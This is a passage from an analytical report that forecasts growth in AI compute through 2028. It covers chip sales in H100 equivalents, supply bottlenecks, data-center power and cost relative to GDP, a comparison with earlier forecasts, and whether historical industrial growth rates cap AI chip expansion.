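| 2 | Advanced logic wafers | TSMC is converting older lines, and its extra 3-nanometer fab opens in 2028 | About two years in Taiwan, longer elsewhere |
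| 3 | Power for data centers | New turbines have long waits, but some developers already have equipment or grid connections | Under two years at the best sites, up to about five with a new turbine order |
| 4 | Advanced packaging | Lines were nearly full in 2025, but capacity has grown very fast | Probably less than for a fab |

Packaging ranks last, even though it was one of the two main limits in 2025, because it has been growing faster than the other inputs and a packaging line needs less complex equipment than a fab. Power should move to first place if finished chips begin to pile up in warehouses, and logic wafers should move there if memory prices fall while TSMC's 3-nanometer lines stay full.

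## Turning historical rates into a forecast of AI compute

By Epoch AI's count, chip designers sold computing power equal to about 5.3 million H100s in 2024, and growth since then implies about 14 million in 2025. If sales have kept growing at the recent rate, they will reach about 36 million in 2026 and bring the total ever sold to about 56 million. To forecast later years from historical rates, a forecaster has to separate growth in physical output, which can be compared with growth in aircraft or solar panel production, from growth that comes from better chips.

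### Measured growth in AI compute

Epoch AI publishes all the rates in the table, but they describe different quantities and periods.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 | 5 |
| Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Compute sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Total stock | 2025 | 3 | 8 |
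| Largest site, in H100 equivalents | Since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Largest site, in megawatts | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 |

Growth of 2.5x a year is a better starting point for a forecast than the 2022–2025 trend of 3.3x a year, because the trend includes a surge in 2023 that is unlikely to recur. Sales grew sixfold that year, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's H100 was new. The 3.3x estimate, which has a 90% range of 2.7x to 4.1x, averages that surge with the slower growth since. Over three years, annual sales would grow 36-fold at 3.3x a year, compared with 16-fold at 2.5x.

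Epoch AI estimates that additions to the stock of AI compute rose 2.7-fold in 2025. The stock itself grew faster than that, because additions had grown even faster in earlier years.

The largest site has grown faster than total sales partly because companies are putting more of their chips in one place. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, Colossus 1 in Tennessee had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, about 2.0% of the total sold by then. New Carlisle had 470,000 in December 2025, about 2.4% of the total sold by that date. The size of the largest site is a poor guide to the world total because it also jumps whenever one company finishes a building.

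Sales growth may still be slowing, but the evidence Epoch AI found for this was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by July 2026. A single quarter can also overstate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google TPUs shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, which would mean 16-fold growth in a year if it continued.

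The sales estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction for most chips. An error that stays the same from year to year cancels out of the growth factor, so the growth rates are more reliable than the totals.

### Physical volume and better chips

The split uses a simple product:

compute growth = growth in physical volume × growth in compute per unit

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

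The sales data allow the same calculation for nearly all AI chips. The table compares the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024, using the estimates as of January 2026. It leaves out Amazon's oldest AI chips because the data don't include their power ratings.

| Physical unit | Growth in volume | Growth in compute per unit | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.47 | 2.01 | 2.96 |
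| Power rating of the chips | 2.05 | 1.45 | 2.96 |

Chip counts understate how much factories' work has grown, because chips have become larger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large dies, while the H100 has one. Counting each Blackwell as two chips raises the growth in volume from 1.47 to about 1.9. Whether measured this way or by the total power rating of the chips sold, physical growth in 2025 was close to 2.0, the high rate from the historical cases. The total power rating had also at least doubled in both 2023 and 2024.

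Estimates of the yearly gain from better chips are fairly consistent. The sales data show performance per watt growing by a factor of 1.45 a year, and the two growth rates for the largest site imply 1.43. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (90% range 1.36 to 1.66), well above its longer-run estimate of about 1.3.

These gains come in spurts. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A factor of 1.45 is therefore reasonable for a forecast of several years but unreliable for any single year.

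Compute growth equals growth in megawatts multiplied by the gain in compute per watt. Using the gain per chip (2.01x) instead would give compute growth of 4.1x for 2025, rather than about 3x.

### Forecasts at different physical rates

The table applies a gain of 1.45 per watt to the low, middle and high historical rates. A fourth row uses a physical growth factor of 2.3, the rate for the largest site's power and close to the average Odenweller and colleagues found for emergency ramp-ups. All four rows start from an illustrative 10 gigawatts of new AI data centers a year and use Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt.

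| Scenario | Physical growth factor | Compute growth factor | Power added in the third year | Cost in the third year | Increase in annual compute additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.7 | 17 GW | $0.7 trillion | 5-fold |
| Middle | 1.4 | 2.0 | 27 GW | $1.1 trillion | 8-fold |
| High | 2.0 | 2.9 | 80 GW | $3.3 trillion | 24-fold |
| Extreme | 2.3 | 3.3 | 122 GW | $5.0 trillion | 37-fold |

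Raising the annual growth multiple from 2.0 to 2.3 adds 42 gigawatts and $1.7 trillion to a single year's construction after three years. The high and extreme rows also require every supplier, from memory makers to turbine manufacturers, to keep pace.

The largest buyers' spending in 2025 would have paid for roughly ten gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion that year. Ten gigawatts may be too low for the world as a whole. Using Epoch AI's allowance of 2.5 watts of total facility power for each watt of chip power, the chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 would need about 14 gigawatts if they all ran at once, though some had not yet been installed in a data center by the end of the year.

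The cost per gigawatt may also be lower for some buyers. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. The cost is probably lower there because Amazon designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. At that price, the extreme scenario would cost $3.9 trillion in the third year instead of $5.0 trillion.

Spending in 2026 has been close to the high scenario. The same five companies are on course to spend more than $800 billion, about double the 2025 figure. Part of the increase probably reflects higher prices, because 2.5x growth in compute with a 1.45x gain in compute per watt implies only about 1.7x physical growth.

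The middle rate is still the better central estimate for 2027 and 2028, because the power rating of AI chips sold at least doubled in each of three years, and no historical case kept doubling output for more than four years. The table gives the result in H100 equivalents, starting from estimated sales of 36 million in 2026.

| Scenario | Compute sold in 2028 (million H100 equivalents) | Total ever sold by the end of 2028 (million) |
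|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 | 230 |
| Middle | 150 | 280 |
| High | 300 | 460 |

The totals differ by only a factor of two because all three scenarios include the same chips sold through 2026. An estimate of the stock two years ahead is therefore much more reliable than an estimate of that year's sales.

### The cost as a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of American AI data centers by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. This would require investing about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, including early spending on the later projects. If the 183 gigawatts ran constantly, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 38% of annual US electricity generation in the early 2020s.

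The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so its share of the illustrative 10 gigawatts would be about 7. From that base, additions would need to grow by a factor of only about 1.3 a year to reach 183 gigawatts by 2032. Yet relative to GDP, even this buildout would be larger than the earlier American infrastructure booms, including electrification and highways.

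The next table adds more comparisons. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and British railway figures come from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, and the 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI. The scenario rows assume that the United States pays for 72% of the total and has a GDP of about $35 trillion, the average that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply.

| Spending | Share of GDP a year |
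|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo program, peak years | 0.4% |
| US computing infrastructure, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Middle scenario, third year | 2.3% |
| US AI buildout, 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% |
| British railways, average for 1841–1850 | about 4% |
| High scenario, third year | 6.7% |
| Extreme scenario, third year | 10% |
| US aircraft purchases, wartime peak | about 10% of prewar GDP |

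The middle scenario is expensive, but private investors have financed spending on that scale before. Spending in the high scenario would exceed that of the British railway boom, and in the extreme scenario it would match wartime aircraft purchases, which the government paid for. Private companies could spend that much only if AI revenue grew very fast or governments contributed. Cost alone is a good reason to doubt that physical growth can stay at 2.0 or more through 2028.

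### How earlier forecasts have done

Situational Awareness forecast the largest training clusters by assuming that training compute would keep growing tenfold every two years. The essay series also cited historical precedents, including wartime borrowing and China's two decades of investing more than 40% of GDP, to argue that spending $1 trillion a year on AI, about 3% of American GDP, would not be unprecedented. These precedents are evidence of what an economy can pay for, but they offer little evidence of how fast chip and power suppliers can expand.

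For AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The projection assumed that chip efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production by a factor of 1.65. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production.

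The table compares both forecasts with the record. The spending figure for 2025 comes from Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: largest cluster, 2024 | 100,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 |
| Situational Awareness: largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents; 1 GW | About 1.1 million expected from July; 1.04 GW in November |
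| Situational Awareness: largest cluster, 2028 | 10 million H100 equivalents; 10 GW | 3.7 million planned by January; 2.3 GW planned by mid-year |
| Situational Awareness: world AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Over $800 billion of capital spending by five companies |
| Dean: compute sold in 2025 | 11 million H100 equivalents | About 14 million |
| Dean: growth factor of the stock, 2025 | 2.1 | 3 |
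| Dean: power needed for AI, 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| Dean: AI data center spending, 2025 | $400 billion | Just under $450 billion of capital spending by 14 companies |

The cluster forecast was accurate for two years, but its 2028 figure of 10 gigawatts looks too high. No site in Epoch AI's ranking is planned to reach even 3 gigawatts by then. Current plans imply that the largest site's computing power will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year from mid-2026 to January 2028, down from 3.3. Developers can build a large site in under two years, so they could still add projects that finish in 2028, but reaching 10 gigawatts would require a sharp acceleration.

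The essay series' projections for 2030 are harder to defend. They put global AI investment at $8 trillion a year and AI chips' use of advanced wafers at four times TSMC's 2024 capacity. If that capacity grew by 14% a year, the rate SEMI forecasts for advanced chips, it would be only slightly more than double its 2024 level by 2030.

Dean's forecast was too low on all four measures. It predicted a stock of 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the actual 20 million, but only because Dean started from a higher estimate for 2024. The power forecast was further off because Dean assumed about 750 watts per H100 equivalent for 2025, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 1,500 watts across all the chips sold.

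The error in chip production is more useful for other forecasters. Dean first estimated that packaging and memory capacity would double each year, then lowered this to growth by a factor of 1.65 because newer chips would be harder to make. TSMC's packaging capacity grew by a factor of 1.9 in 2025, so the first estimate was closer. It is too early to test Dean's forecast that limited wafer supply will slow production growth to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027.

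Historical rates would have predicted 2025 sales correctly only if the forecaster had chosen the high rate. Starting from 5.3 million H100 equivalents in 2024 and using Dean's efficiency gain of 1.35, the middle rate gives sales of 10 million in 2025, and the high rate gives 14 million, which matches actual sales. A forecaster had good reasons to choose the high rate at the time, because buyers were spending heavily and packaging and memory plants could still convert capacity from other products. By late 2026 those plants have much less capacity left to convert, which favors a lower rate for the next few years.

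## Whether historical rates are a ceiling for AI compute

No industry in the historical cases doubled its output every year for more than four years. That record is a ceiling for AI only if nothing can make the AI chip supply chain grow faster than earlier industries did. Some forecasters expect lead times or a shortage of skilled workers to keep growth at historical rates. Others think AI could exceed those rates because very profitable AI companies could pay for faster growth now, a government could mobilize industry for AI, or AI could later automate the factories. Each of these claims needs different evidence. For example, a rise in chip rental prices is evidence about whether companies can pay for faster growth, but not about whether AI could automate factories.

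### Longer lead times for larger projects

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) pointed out that a person can rent an AI chip within minutes, but a large enough order requires new fabs. In 2025 Epoch AI based a forecast on this observation, arguing that investors can't be sure a huge investment in compute will pay off, so they expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns. Larger steps also take longer, by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute.

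| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

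Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute. Its compute spending had grown by a factor of 2.2 in a year, and at that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, so a single delay of 1.8 years would move the date only to about 2032. The forecast is later because the delays accumulate, as each step starts late and then takes longer. Reaching $1 trillion in 2035 implies average growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year, equal to the median for output in the historical cases.

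A long lead time slows growth only if builders wait for the results of one project before starting the next. Suppose a fab takes four years to build, and a chipmaker starts one in year 1, two in year 2 and four in year 3. One fab opens in year 5, two in year 6 and four in year 7, so openings double every year. If the chipmaker waits until the first fab is running before it starts the next two, those open in year 9 instead of year 6.

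AI companies have not delayed expanding their compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion of capital spending across the industry in 2027. Higher prices account for part of this growth, and the model's longest delays would come at a scale no company has reached. But growth has sped up, although Epoch AI had expected it to slow soon.

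The lead-time argument is more convincing for the factories that supply AI companies than for the companies themselves, because suppliers such as TSMC and the turbine makers behave more like the investors in the argument.

Lead times also vary a lot among projects of similar size. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Estimates for fabs differ partly because they use different starting points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of 635 fabs that took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* gives 28 to 32 months from construction to volume production in East Asia. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years includes permits and preparation, which companies can sometimes begin before they have the money to build.

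Whether a growth ceiling holds depends on the quantity it covers. *Compute at Scale* (2023) judged that the data center industry was unlikely to grow faster than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. American data centers used only 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, so the claim held for the whole industry that year. But the total power rating of the AI chips sold at least doubled, so a 40% limit would have been far too low for AI.

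### Skilled workers

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that shortages of skilled people also limit how fast the chip industry can expand. They think growth in manufacturing alone is unlikely to give the world a cumulative capacity of more than 10³⁶ floating-point operations by 2034.

That limit is very high. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the world had 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If that number tripled every year and the chips always ran at full speed, they would perform about 10³⁴ operations by the end of 2034, or 1% of the limit. The finding makes some scenarios of extreme growth less likely, but it is no reason to expect AI compute to grow as slowly as older industries did. Negele and colleagues themselves consider a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible.

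The worker shortage is worse in some countries. A study described by The Edge Singapore projects that American chipmakers will lack up to 157,000 skilled full-time workers by 2030, which could delay TSMC's plans for a dozen plants in Arizona. Only about 3% of American engineering students enter the chip industry, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026).

Fabs can't simplify jobs for beginners as wartime aircraft plants did, because they have already automated most of the simple steps. An engineer who builds AI systems for an American chip factory is less worried about technicians, because new ones can learn entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks and earn a full qualification in two years. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the difficulty is often finding people with experience in a particular job and keeping workers in demanding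 roles, rather than a lack of formal education, so training programs alone may not be enough.

### Paying for faster growth

If AI earns enough, buyers could pay suppliers to expand much faster than usual. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looks for signs of such demand by comparing the number of tokens the world uses with the number its chips could produce. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write.

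The supply estimate covers two of Nvidia's newest chip types, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that all of these chips were running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. For each type of request, it calculated how long the chips would need to do the arithmetic and to move data from memory, and used the longer time where the two could overlap. It then adjusted the calculation to match 111 real test runs. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those from AI agents working on large programs.

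Epoch AI estimates that this supply grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. At those rates, demand nearly triples each year relative to supply. The demand figures are rough because they mix large models with small ones and tokens read with tokens written. At the start, the world was also processing only about 5 billion tokens a second, which the chips could have handled with capacity to spare unless most requests were very long.

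Prices suggest that compute has since become scarcer. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term rental prices are more than 40% above their February low. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the short-term rate. The post argues that prices could rise much further, because an H100 that did the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price.

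High prices make buyers willing to pay for speed, but suppliers may have little speed to sell. The same post divides the yearly tripling of compute into three parts:

| Source of growth | Annual growth factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | Progress in chip technology |
| New fabs | 1.2 | Supply of lithography machines, until at least 2030 |
| Wafers taken from other products | 1.8 | AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers rises from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027 |

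Together, the new fabs and the reallocated wafers give physical growth by a factor of about 2.2 a year, slightly above the high historical rate. Once AI uses nearly all the advanced wafers, growth can come only from the new fabs, and the physical growth factor falls to 1.2 a year, the low historical rate. Compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The post was written under a two-hour limit, so its split between new fabs and reallocated wafers is approximate, but it is consistent with TSMC's conversion of older production lines in 2026.

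*GATE* assumes that expanding capital faster costs more. For ordinary capital, the extra cost rises with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace quadruples it. For compute, the model uses an exponent of 3 to 5, so doubling the pace multiplies the extra cost by 8 to 32. These exponents are based on a judgment that the supply chain is hard to expand, not on measurements. The chip shortage of 2020–2023 supports that judgment, since TSMC's spending rose much faster than the world's wafer capacity.

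A single company can grow faster than the whole industry by outbidding others for chips. That is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest training runs will keep growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. But companies can't all increase their shares of the chip supply at once. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now.

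So far, buyers have achieved fast physical growth largely by paying to move existing capacity to AI. Fabs they pay for in 2027 would add few wafers before 2029.

### What a national project could add

In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much compute an American "AI Manhattan Project" could gather. They assumed the government would combine private companies' computing resources and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today.

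Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers to get 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They concluded that the project could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by then. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had judged a run of that size feasible by the end of the decade.

Private companies are overtaking the projection without a national project. If the United States has kept its 72% share of the world's AI compute, it will have about 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, whereas Berg and Ho expected 27 million at the end of 2027. Those chips belong to many owners, and Berg and Ho estimate that combining them would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Consolidation is the fastest step a government could take, but it would not increase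 the world's supply of chips.

Power would probably be a bigger problem than Berg and Ho expected. They calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming that the chips run at 40% utilization and use proportionately less power. But a chip can draw most of its rated power while completing only 40% of its peak number of operations. Without the reduction for utilization, the calculation gives about 18 gigawatts. Berg and Ho proposed using gas-fired plants due to open in 2027, but these would supply only 8.8 gigawatts, so the government would also have to take power from existing plants.

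A government could help most where private suppliers hesitate to expand because they fear overbuilding. It could guarantee purchases from memory and turbine makers, as the American government did for aircraft makers. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government put some orders ahead of others, but it has no such power over fabs in Taiwan or ASML's factories in the Netherlands. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, and it could also cut off the chips the project needs.

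The wartime record suggests that mobilization can sustain physical growth of 2.0 or more, but not immediately. American aircraft production took almost four years to reach its peak. An AI project that began in 2027 could redirect turbines and existing chips within months, but most of the extra wafers would arrive in 2029 or later.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

The largest challenge to treating historical rates as a ceiling is the possibility of an economy that no longer needs human workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. The calculation comes from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, on how quickly factories, machines and power plants could produce more of themselves.

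Suppose an economy makes a single product that serves as material, machine and building. With $75 of machines and buildings, it makes $100 of the product a year. It uses $45 of that as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment. If it turns the remaining $45 into new machines and buildings, its capital grows by 45/75, or 60%, a year.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries at once:

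(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

*x* lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, the table *A* gives the materials and services used up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* gives the capital needed. *I* is the identity matrix, so the left side is the output left over after supplying those materials, services and replacements. The right side is the new capital required for growth at the rate *g*. The solution is the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate.

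Binder replaces workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and data centers in which one eight-chip server does the cognitive work of about 130 people. Production methods are otherwise unchanged. The table gives the results after allowing for construction delays and the higher cost of mining and energy.

| How hard factories run | Share of output that people consume | Annual growth factor | Doubling time |
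|---|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | None | 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| As in a national emergency | Nearly half | 1.4 | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | None | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Every hour of the week | Roughly 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 years |

These factors are close to those of the fastest historical ramp-ups, but in Binder's model the whole economy would grow at that pace. Wartime aircraft makers drew on other industries, which could not have supplied such growth for long. In the model, suppliers grow as fast as their customers, so rapid growth can last much longer.

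The result does not depend on using American data. A less detailed version of the calculation for other rich countries gives growth factors from about 1.5 in Germany to 2.0 in France. The source of energy matters more. Before allowing for delays and depletion, the emergency rate is a factor of 2.2 a year with today's mainly fossil-fueled grid, but only 1.4 if solar panels and batteries at 2023 costs supply all the electricity.

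An economy could not reach these rates immediately. The United States produces many services and consumer goods but too little machinery and metal for maximum growth, so it would first have to build up heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, would take about four years to double. With half of output invested and a six-month construction delay, the next doubling would take a little over two years. Binder also considers cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older production methods that used more labor and less capital, which might eventually let the economy double every four to eight months.

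All of this depends on automating almost every job. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which automation spreads gradually and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The tasks that people still do then limit output. In their preliminary results, output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Bottlenecks are important in both models, but the results differ because Binder assumes that human labor is no longer one.

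Binder's model also can't predict when, or whether, an economy will become fully automated. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

*Explosive growth from substitution* suggests a way to watch for such growth. British growth took off around 1800, when coal and steam power freed industry from its dependence on land, and land rents stayed nearly flat while population and wages rose. The equivalent sign today would be labor making up a falling share of the cost of AI and everything needed to produce it. Nobody has yet seriously estimated that share, and labor's share of the whole economy had not declined much by the mid-2020s.

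### Chip factories in an automated economy

One reader of Binder's series objected that advanced chips might hold back the expansion, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new fabs take years to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. Binder conceded that the model might miss a bottleneck within a larger industry.

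A later part of the series adds separate delays for each industry, including the time it takes to bring a finished fab into full production. The growth rate for the whole economy barely changes. But it also gives a simple formula that shows why delays matter more as growth speeds up:

*g* = *k*e^(−*gL*)

Here *k* is the annual growth rate without any delay and *L* is the delay in years. If *k* is 2, an economy with no delay grows by a factor of 7.4 a year. A delay of six months lowers this to 3.1, and a delay of two years, about as long as it takes to build a fab in Taiwan, lowers it to 1.8. Doubling *k* with a two-year delay raises the factor only from 1.8 to 2.2. An industry that supplies its own machines therefore gains much more from building factories faster than from making each factory more productive.

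Binder's answer is reasonable for the economy as a whole, where chips are one input among hundreds, but much weaker for AI compute, which can grow only through a larger supply of advanced chips or better designs. The model uses American industry averages, so it does not treat ASML's lithography machines as a separate input. Building capacity in advance also requires ASML and its suppliers to expand years before that.

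If AI could do all office and computer work at ten times human speed, the engineer at the American chip factory expects that advanced chip capacity would grow about 17–18% a year over the next two to three years instead of 14%, an improvement of 20–30%. After three years at the higher rate, the world would have only about 11% more advanced capacity than at 14%.

AI could analyze faults and plan construction much faster, but a wafer would still spend months in the fab before anyone could test the result. Concrete would still need time to harden, and new machines would need weeks or months of trials. The engineer expects humanoid robots to add little, because advanced fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

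The engineer calls this estimate a guess, and it largely assumes that equipment makers will keep growing slowly. Automated factories could build more lithography machines to equip more fabs over ten years, but they could not do much of this in two or three, even in Binder's model, where heavy industry has to expand first. The engineer's estimate is therefore a better guide to the first few years after AI can do most human work, and Binder's is a better guide to the period after that. The distinction hardly matters for 2027 and 2028, because companies have already started building most of the fabs that will supply chips in those years.
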